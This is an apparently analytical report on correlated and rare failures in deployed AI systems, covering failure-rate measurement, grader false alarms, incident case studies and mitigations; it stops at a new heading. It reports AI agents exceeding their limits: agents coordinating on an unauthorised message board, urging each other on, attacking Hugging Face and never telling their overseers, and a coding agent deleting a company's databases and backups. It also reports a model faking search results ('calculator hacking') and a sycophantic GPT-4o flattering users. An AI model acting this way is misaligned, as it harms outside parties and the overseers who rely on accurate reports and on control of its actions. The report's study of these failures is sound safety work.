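Suppose an operator sends every request to two models and has a person review any disagreement. Each model fails on one request in 1,000. If the models fail independently, both fail on one request in a million. If the second model fails on 40% of the requests where the first fails, both fail on 400 in a million.

A joint failure goes unnoticed only if both models give the same wrong answer. For illustration, the table assumes this happens in 60% of joint failures, as on HELM.

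| Per million requests | Independent failures | 40% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| First model fails | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both models fail | 1 | 400 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.6 | 240 |
| Only the second model fails (false alarms) | 999 | 600 |

If failures were independent, the check would miss about one in 1,700 of the first model's errors, or 600 a day at a billion daily requests. With 40% overlap, it would miss nearly a quarter of them, or 240,000 a day. To reduce joint failures to a tenth of the first model's failure rate, the overlap would have to be no more than 10%.

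The 40% is an assumption, and the right figure may vary a lot between pairs of models. In the 1986 experiment the average overlap was about 2%, but for one pair it was 100%. An operator can measure the overlap by collecting 100 failures of the first model and sending the same requests to the second. At one failure in 1,000, collecting them takes about 100,000 requests.

Collecting 100 examples of a failure that happens once in a billion requests would take about 100 billion requests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at such low rates, and that the other arguments for independence aren't strong enough either. The experiments in this section don't support using the overlap measured on common failures to estimate the overlap on rare ones.

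A less accurate second model can be a better check if it shares fewer of the first model's failures. If the operator instead used one that failed ten times as often, once in 100 requests, but on only 5% of the requests where the first model fails, joint failures would drop from 400 to 50 per million requests, while false alarms would rise from 600 to nearly 10,000. That could be worthwhile for large payments, where a person can review each alarm, but probably not for ordinary chat.

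## Failure rates measured in real traffic

Once a service is running, its developer can estimate the failure rate by grading a random sample of real responses, without guessing what users will ask. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI use old conversations to forecast how often a new model will fail, then check the forecasts after its release.

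### Replaying conversations with a new model

Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Generate the next response with the new model.
3. Search these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Grade every response for each known kind. The share that the grader flags is the forecast.
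5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real responses in the same way and compare.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They used GPT-5 to grade the conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about a tool's results. Their forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new forecasts before looking at the results.

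The sample leaves out OpenAI's business accounts, the API, Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People might well choose a temporary chat for a sensitive subject, so failure rates there could differ.

Tests built from real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled about 5% of the real conversations and about 5% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the examples from ordinary evaluations.

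Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools. They then gave a detector a real session and a simulated one, and it had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulation only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original session, the code, and records of past tool use, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

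### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a standard OpenAI evaluation that uses hard prompts, which had caused failures in the past. They looked at kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed on any prompt, so the evaluation predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the hard prompts in seven.

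Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation comes from the large differences between kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.4 presented facts it had made up in 322 of every 100,000 responses and promoted extremism in fewer than five, so any forecast that gets such differences roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

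The simulation was more accurate than that simple assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate on average. It was more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Developers most need to know about those large changes, but they can't tell in advance which rates will change.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11 per 100,000 was much closer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, but five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by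 more than a factor of two, all of them too low.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the same model. The largest errors remained, so they came mostly from differences between the simulation and the live service rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI can probably fix much of this mismatch, because the simulation generated responses with different software from the live service.

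### Failures too rare for the sample

A developer can't predict a new kind of failure from the previous model's rates, but might find it with the search in step 3. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their search would have caught it before release.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered the prediction that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of responses, or one in 35,000. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 responses would contain 20 cases on average, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. They assumed that their search would find any new kind with at least ten cases, and it found none. There is little evidence for this assumption, because the only new kind they could test the search on was calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

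OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would appear about once in a sample as large as those for the three earlier models. The table gives the number of failures a day at each limit. The last column assumes a volume close to ChatGPT's likely current one.

| Failure rate | At 1 billion messages a day | At 5 billion messages a day |
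|---|---|---|
| 1 in 35,000 (limit for new kinds) | 28,600 | 143,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 (limit for measurement) | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 500 |

A failure just below the second limit could therefore happen nearly 25,000 times a day without the simulation reliably detecting it. A one-in-ten-million failure has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the estimate for this, as in importance sampling. But a new tool could still cause failures that no old conversation would reveal.

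### Rates that change from week to week

Failure rates can also change while a model is in service. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly rates varied within each deployment with how much rates changed between successive models. They left out GPT-5.4 because its data covered too short a period. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between models. Above the 75th percentile, changes between models were larger, so the largest changes tended to come with new models.

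Some of the weekly variation may be chance. If a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses, a sample of 200,000 responses spread over seven weeks would contain about three cases a week. Even with a constant rate, weekly counts would typically range from one to five. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during deployments, so Williams and colleagues can't attribute the remaining variation to users alone.

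Still, these results make a constant p hard to defend, even when the developer releases no new model. One week's rate may be a poor guide to the next week's, and daily failure counts can vary far more than they would at a constant rate. At a billion requests a day and an average rate of 10 failures per 100,000 requests, the standard deviation of daily failures would be about 316 if the rate were constant, but about 30,000 if the daily rate had a standard deviation of 30% of its mean.

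Weekly variation also makes new models harder to judge. If failures rise by 50% in the week after a release, the new model may be worse, or users may have asked about different things. A developer could separate the two by sending the same week's requests to the old and new models.

### Users in distress and failures of the model

Many published rates describe users rather than model failures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them received a bad response.

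OpenAI reports that an update reduced the model's failures in such conversations by 65% to 80%, but does not give the failure rates before or after. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The updated model met OpenAI's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the other 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

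*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,499,397 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment", in which an AI distorts a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe form was "reality distortion potential", in which Claude confirmed a delusion or gave made-up information. The study also measured how many users were severely vulnerable, such as those in an acute crisis, but a user's vulnerability is not in itself a failure of the model.

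The table puts these measurements on one scale, along with failure rates for GPT-5.4 from the deployment simulation study.

| What the figure counts | Rate per 100,000 | Describes |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 70 | Users |
| ChatGPT messages with such signs | 10 | Users |
| GPT-5.4 responses that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 | Model |
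| Weekly ChatGPT users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 150 | Users |
| ChatGPT messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 50 | Users |
| GPT-5.4 responses that give unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 | Model |
| Claude conversations with a severely vulnerable user | about 330 | Users |
| Claude conversations with severe reality distortion potential | 76 | Model |
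| Claude conversations in which the user seems to have adopted a false belief | 48 | Outcome |

Dividing one row by another would be misleading. The 3.7 unsafe responses and the 50 messages with signs of suicidal thoughts come from different months and models and rely on different definitions, so it would be wrong to conclude that 7% of suicidal messages get an unsafe response. The 48 Claude conversations aren't a subset of the 76, because they include cases where Sharma and colleagues rated the potential for distortion as only moderate. The 48 is probably too low, since a user who later acts on a false belief may never tell Claude.

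Rates per user and per message can differ widely for the same problem. If ChatGPT users send about 30 messages a week each, about 0.3% of them would send a message with signs of psychosis or mania each week if every such message came from a different person. OpenAI's figure is 0.07%, so an affected user would send about four on average. A grader that reads one message at a time may also miss problems that develop slowly. OpenAI's post about recognising context says signs of risk are sometimes "spread across messages", but the graders in the deployment simulation study judged only the last response.

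The rate varies even more with the subject of the conversation. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

The study also covered over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that period, with a sharp rise around June 2025. That was soon after Anthropic released two new models, but the overall increase was gradual, and the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on complaints would probably miss the problem.

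### When false alarms outnumber failures

All these studies depend on automatic graders, because nobody can read a million conversations. When failures are rare, even an accurate grader can produce more false alarms than real detections. Suppose a grader catches a share s of failures and wrongly flags a share f of good responses. If the true failure rate is p, the share it flags is

sp + f(1 − p).

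The table gives the results for a million responses and a grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags one good response in 1,000.

| True failure rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

In the last row, the measured rate is about 100 times the true one. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues run a system at Pinterest that estimates what share of views go to content that breaks the platform's rules. Their paper, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), uses the second row's rates to explain why false alarms matter more than misses when violations are rare.

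If the developer knows s and f, they can recover the true rate by solving the formula for p:

p = (measured rate − f)/(s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models, and adds a confidence interval. But for rare failures, the correction is very sensitive to f. In the third row, the measured rate is 0.109%, and the correction gives the true rate of 0.01%. If the developer believed that f was 0.105% instead of 0.1%, the estimate would fall by more than half, and at 0.11% it would be negative. To measure f to within about 5%, people would have to check about 400,000 good responses, which would yield about 400 false alarms.

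A grader can also miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic judge that caught only about a fifth of defects when evaluating agents that handle customers' transactions. In one dataset, it flagged nothing. Correcting for the judge's errors can't recover the true failure rate there, because many different true rates could produce a measured rate of zero.

Even a low false-alarm rate can inflate the published figures substantially. In Anthropic's study, a quick screening model passed 110,233 conversations to the main grader, which rated about 1,140 as having severe reality distortion potential. A false-alarm rate of 1% among the screened conversations would produce nearly that many even if none were real. Sharma and colleagues compared the grader's ratings with a human's for 50 conversations on seven scales. Its severity ratings matched the human's 74% of the time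 and were within one level 96% of the time. This agreement is decent, but 50 conversations are too few to rule out a 1% false-alarm rate. Missed cases would lower the figures, and in a separate check the screening model discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

False alarms are a greater concern for OpenAI's rarest categories. Its grader flagged 4.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses for extremism, and a false-alarm rate of one in 20,000 would account for all of them. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier safety reports, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

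Grader errors can also make a forecast seem more accurate than it is, since the same grader is used for both the forecast and the result. For example, a grader might catch every failure but also wrongly flag 10 responses per 100,000. If the true failure rate falls from 10 per 100,000 to 5, the measured rate falls only from 20 to 15. A forecast of 20 would then look a third too high, even though the true rate it implies is twice the actual one.

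The simplest remedy for false alarms is to have people check every flagged response. In the last row of the table, they would read about 1,009 responses to find the nine real failures. That is feasible, but it wouldn't find the one failure that the grader missed, and privacy rules may prevent people from reading the responses. In Anthropic's main sample, only automated systems processed the conversations.

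Pinterest can show its content to human experts more easily than an AI company can show them its users' conversations. Dobi and colleagues compare a grader with the majority votes of three human reviewers before relying on it. They oversample content that people see often and that a risk model rates as dangerous, then correct the estimate for this. If the measured rate jumps, they grade the same items again and send those that most affect the estimate to experts before treating the rise as real. An AI company could adopt much of this for conversations that users have agreed to share.

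OpenAI and Anthropic both measured their own products, and outsiders can't inspect the underlying conversations. Williams and colleagues published results that count against their method, including its failure to beat the previous model's rates, which makes their account more credible. They also repeated the simulation with 100,000 public conversations from WildChat, as an outside researcher could. Those forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent traffic. Outsiders could therefore make rough forecasts, but they would need OpenAI's production data to check them.

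## Incidents in which many requests failed together

Companies sometimes publish accounts of days when a shared fault made many requests fail. Five incidents between April 2025 and July 2026 involved a chatbot, a model provider's servers, a coding agent, a fleet of driverless taxis and a large group of agents under test.

### An update that changed ChatGPT for everyone

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes a Reddit post in which a person said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

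The fault was in the model. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Anyone who used GPT-4o that weekend got the new version, but OpenAI does not say what share of replies were sycophantic.

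OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy before the release, and the model did well on the tests it did have. In an A/B test, which compares how different users respond to two versions, the small group given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results. A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped, because if users like flattery, more data would only make OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

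Tests can also find a problem without stopping a release. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to flatter less and give shorter answers. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the one from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, although fewer than August's model. Its score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. OpenAI published these results on the day of the release.

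### Three bugs in the servers that run Claude

A model can also start giving worse answers when nobody has changed it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the software that served Claude to users in August and September 2025.

Starting on August 5, the first bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made this misrouting much more common. The table gives the shares that Anthropic reported.

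| Where and when | Share sent to the wrong servers |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 requests, from August 5 | 0.8% |
| Sonnet 4 requests, worst hour of August 31 | 16% |
| Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% |
| Requests through Google Cloud's Vertex AI | under 0.0004% |
| Claude Code users with at least one such message | about 30% |

In the worst hour, about one in six of all Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, though the problem affected fewer than one in 250,000 requests on Google's platform. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the misrouted requests got noticeably worse answers.

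Routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, the next one probably would too. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, 91% of developers who sent 300 messages during the period would have had at least one misrouted. The actual share of users was about 30%. Part of the gap may come from people who sent few messages, but sticky routing would also produce a gap by concentrating the errors on fewer people.

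The second bug, on August 25, made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious syntax errors in code. The third came from a change to how Claude selects each token, which Anthropic deployed at about the same time. Anthropic had removed an old workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had been hiding a different fault, which could make the software drop the most likely token. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests either bug affected.

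Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation late in the month, about three weeks after the first bug. Engineers rolled back the second bug on September 2 and the third between September 4 and 12. They released a fix for the routing on September 4, but it took two more weeks to reach every platform. Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on its status page (*Model output quality*, 2025) on September 17, six weeks after it began.

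Anthropic's tests missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its scores changed little. The three bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random variation. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, where they could catch a routing error that a test of the model alone would miss.

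### Changes around the model in Claude Code

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse, this time in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to make the agent faster. It reversed this after 34 days.
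- On March 26, it started deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat on every later turn, so the agent kept forgetting why it had done things. Engineers fixed this after 15 days.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the agent's code worse. It removed the instruction after four days.

The API had none of these problems, so measuring p by calling the same models directly would have missed all three, even with a very large sample. A failure rate describes a whole product, including its settings and instructions, and the product can change while the model stays the same.

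The first change was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort, but the company underestimated how much users would mind. The second change introduced a bug that went undetected in human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. The bug appeared only in sessions resumed after being left idle, and an unrelated display change hid it from most of the staff who tried to reproduce it. Many employees were also using a different build from the public one. When Anthropic later gave two of its models the faulty code and all the relevant context to review, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

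The instruction to be brief passed several weeks of internal testing. A 3% drop appeared only during the investigation, in one of a broader set of evaluations. Drops this small are hard to detect. If a model's score falls from 70% to 67%, a test needs about 3,800 independent questions for each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It needs fewer if both versions answer the same questions.

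Anthropic doesn't say what share of users or sessions had a problem. The closest thing to an outside measurement is an audit by Stella Laurenzo (InfoQ, 2026). She analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. The audit is good evidence of a change within those sessions, but it doesn't measure how many other users had the same experience.

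### A power cut that stopped driverless taxis

An outside event can put every copy of a system in the same difficult situation at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but these requests backed up, and some waiting cars added to the congestion.

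A small excess of requests can produce long delays. Suppose remote workers can answer ten requests a minute from cars. If nine arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly. If twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits about six minutes. Each car may be as likely to ask for help at a dark traffic light as before. But even if the cars' requests are independent, their failures are not, because whether a car blocks the junction depends on how many others are asking for help.

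Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on, and people retrieved the car in the rest. The count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so dividing it by the 7,000 dark signals would not give a failure rate.

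Some traffic lights went dark as early as noon, but this caused no notable trouble for Waymo's cars. The cars' requests for confirmation surged at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes later. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule when its fleet was small, and the rule had worked in smaller power cuts. A test with one car, or at one junction with its lights out, would probably have gone well too. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in confirmation requests and a way to tell cars that an area has lost power, so that they request confirmation less often.

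The failures were hard to count. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo would not say at a January hearing how many cars had stalled. Waymo released the number of stops three weeks later. The city's transportation authority, the SFCTA, then wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. It appears to have confused stops with cars, since 829 cars made about two stops each. Neither number measures the harm. The SFCTA reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services and that an ambulance lost 40 minutes.

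Some of the stalled cars blocked other Waymo cars. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

### Agents that joined an attack together

Agents that exchange messages can also lead each other into failure. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on hacking tasks, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. The company intended the agents to work separately, but many found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board. Hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

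Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 58% of those on the board took part, compared with 3.5% of all agents if the total was 20,000. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, over 90% joined. If each of those 533 had joined independently with a probability of 3.5%, about 19 would have taken part instead of about 480.

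The agents on the board might well have behaved alike even without influencing each other, because they were working on similar tasks and most of them probably shared a model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a group of 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) names an unreleased internal model as the main one involved and attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

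Still, the agents' written reasoning suggests that contact between agents mattered. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued, in part because of "peers doing it", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). OpenAI describes another that paused over whether an action was authorised, after which a second agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents who discovered the board during the attack joined very quickly. Neither investigation reports running the same model on the same tasks without the board, which would be the best test of how much the messages influenced the agents.

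Having 1,200 agents provided no protection either. A handful considered telling OpenAI what was happening, but none did. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of telling OpenAI, the chance that all 1,200 would stay silent would have been about six in a million.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board, but the people who led the response to a related security problem in early July didn't know about it. Their repairs happened to erase the board, and agents rebuilt it by July 8. A security alert led OpenAI to investigate on July 19, and the next day it linked its agents to the attack, which Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16. OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the internal model.

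The agent counts are probably reliable as rough figures, but the account of what the agents were thinking is less certain. The investigators had too much material to read themselves and relied on AI agents to analyse it. Axios reports that the analysing agents sometimes missed evidence or made confident mistakes.

### Which causes a failure rate would have predicted

A different main cause, or set of causes, linked the failures in each incident. The table compares what happened with what an operator would have expected from a failure rate measured beforehand, assuming that failures were independent.

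| Main cause | Incident | Expected from an independent rate | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | GPT-4o update | Sycophantic replies at the old version's rate | Behaviour changed for all the model's users within two days |
| Shared surrounding software | Claude's servers | A steady share of bad answers | Misrouting rose from 0.8% to 16% and hit some users repeatedly |
| Shared surrounding software | Claude Code | The same quality as before, since the models had not changed | Three product changes lowered quality at different times |
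| Shared outside event | Waymo in the power cut | Occasional delays in different places | Hundreds of cars needed help in the same few hours |
| Contagion between agents | Attack on Hugging Face | A few agents breaking rules separately | About 700 agents acted together |

No one could have predicted these clusters by assuming that each request fails independently at a fixed rate. That assumption comes closest to working for the first weeks of the routing bug, when the share of misrouted requests stayed near 0.8%. Someone who had measured that share could have forecast the next day's total fairly well, but not the rise to 16%. If the service received a million Sonnet 4 requests an hour, a 0.8% rate would imply about 8,000 misrouted requests, give or take roughly 100, while the worst hour would have had 160,000.

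Most of the incidents also fit more than one row. The power cut caused so much trouble because every car followed the same confirmation rule and relied on the same remote staff. The agents in the Hugging Face attack mostly shared a model and a set of impossible tasks, as well as a message board. Contagion might have mattered much less if the agents had been more varied.

Which backups would have worked depends on the cause of the failure. During the GPT-4o weekend, a different company's model would have worked well. In late August 2025, another Claude model would have been a poor substitute because the bugs affected several of them at once. In San Francisco, a second Waymo car would have encountered the same unlit traffic lights and joined the same queue for help.

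### Why five cases can't give a frequency

Five incidents in about 15 months is a poor measure of how often shared faults occur, because somebody had to notice each incident, trace it to a cause and decide to publish the result. Suppose there are ten obvious shared faults, of which people notice 90%, and 1,000 subtle ones, of which they notice 1%. The public would hear of about nine obvious faults and ten subtle ones, and might conclude that the two kinds are equally common, even though subtle faults are 100 times as common.

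Companies also differ in how much they disclose, so one that publishes careful reports can look less reliable than one that publishes nothing. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share as much technical detail as it did about the three server bugs. Besides these five cases, METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

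A frequency also needs a denominator, such as the number of updates, server changes or power cuts that could have caused an incident. The GPT-4o case comes closest to having one, because OpenAI says it had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If that number includes the faulty update, OpenAI withdrew one in five, but with so few updates the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is 0.5% to 72%. Even a complete and unbiased count of five incidents would be consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7 for such a period.

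Incident reports also leave out the faults that tests caught before release. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests missed serious problems in these cases but may have caught many others, so nobody can calculate from the reports what fraction of shared faults gets past testing.

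## How developers, regulators and insurers limit rare failures

Some faults get past testing, so operators also try to limit the harm those faults do after release. The expected harm is the number of requests exposed times the failure rate times the average harm per failure. Correlated failures can concentrate that harm in a single day. Most measures mainly change one of those three factors or the correlation between failures.

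| What changes | Measures | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Testing, filters, a second model as a check | Delay, computing, refused requests |
| Volume exposed | Staged release, rollback | Slower improvements, keeping an old version ready |
| Correlation | Models from different developers, isolated groups of agents | Duplicated engineering, sometimes a weaker model |
| Severity | Spending caps, delayed deletion, separate backups, human approval | Slower work, staff time |

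### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users first. For example, a service with a billion requests a day might send 1% of them to a new model for one day. If none of those ten million requests fail, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in ten million, by the rule of three. At full volume, a rate within that bound could mean up to 300 failures a day.

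| Stage completed without a failure | Requests | Upper bound on daily failures at full volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of traffic for a day | 10 million | 300 |
| 1% for a week | 70 million | 43 |
| 10% for a week | 700 million | 4 |
| All traffic for a week | 7 billion | 0.4 |

The service would need about three years of full traffic without a failure to support a limit of one failure a year, and most developers would have replaced the model by then.

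These bounds assume that failures are independent and that the operator detects all of them. If it detected only one in ten, the first bound would rise from 300 a day to 3,000. If the ten million requests came from 2.5 million users, and the model failed either on all of a user's requests or on none, the trial would amount to only 2.5 million independent tests. The first bound would then be 1,200 a day.

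Some faults appear only at scale, such as the backlog of confirmation requests from Waymo's cars. If full traffic produced 12 requests a minute, a trial with 1% of that traffic would produce one about every eight minutes, and no queue would form. A small trial may also have too few agents for bad behaviour to spread between them.

Whether a trial catches other faults depends on who takes part and when it runs. If the first users are all employees, they may never send the requests that trigger a fault. If a shared fault occurs on one day in a thousand, a one-day trial has a 99.9% chance of missing it, however many requests it includes. A fault can also occur during a trial without anyone reporting it, as when users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

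A staged release helps with faults that users report mostly by limiting the damage while staff react. Suppose an update makes one request in 1,000 fail, users report one failure in 100, and staff investigate after ten reports. On average, 1,000 requests fail before anyone investigates, whatever share of traffic the update handles. If staff then need an hour to withdraw the update, another 42,000 requests fail if it handles all traffic, but only about 420 if it handles 1%.

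### Rollback, permissions and a second model

Rolling back to an earlier version is fast only if the operator keeps that version ready to run. It also brings back that version's faults, including any security holes the update had closed.

Rollback also can't undo what an agent has already done. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's production databases and backups in nine seconds. The most recent surviving copy was three months old. The agent had used an access token with too many permissions. A narrower token might have prevented the loss, and a backup that the agent couldn't reach would have made it much smaller. A 24-hour delay on all deletions would also have given people time to cancel this one, but it would have delayed legitimate deletions too.

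Human approval is expensive if it covers every action. If each approval costs $2 and catches 99% of bad actions, and one action in a million is bad, approval pays for itself only when a bad action would cost more than about $2 million. If one action in 10,000 is bad, the break-even loss is about $20,000. An operator could reserve approval for large payments and irreversible changes. *RADE* cites earlier research finding that people, including experts, tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, so reviewers may miss more bad actions than expected.

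Checking answers with a second model costs money on every request. At a tenth of a cent per call, checking a billion requests a day costs $1 million a day. Suppose each model fails once in 1,000 requests, their failures overlap as in the earlier example, and correct answers always agree. The check then catches about 760,000 errors a day and sends 1.36 million disagreements to people for review. At a dollar per review, the total cost, including the model calls, is about $3 per error caught. If each model failed only once in a million requests, with the same overlap, the cost would be about $1,300 per error caught.

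Firms can also reduce correlation by using different suppliers. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, point out that a second supplier must actually have the capacity to take on the extra traffic. If a supplier with 60% of the market failed and all its customers switched to one with 20%, the second supplier's traffic would quadruple within hours.

### Numerical targets in aviation and AI

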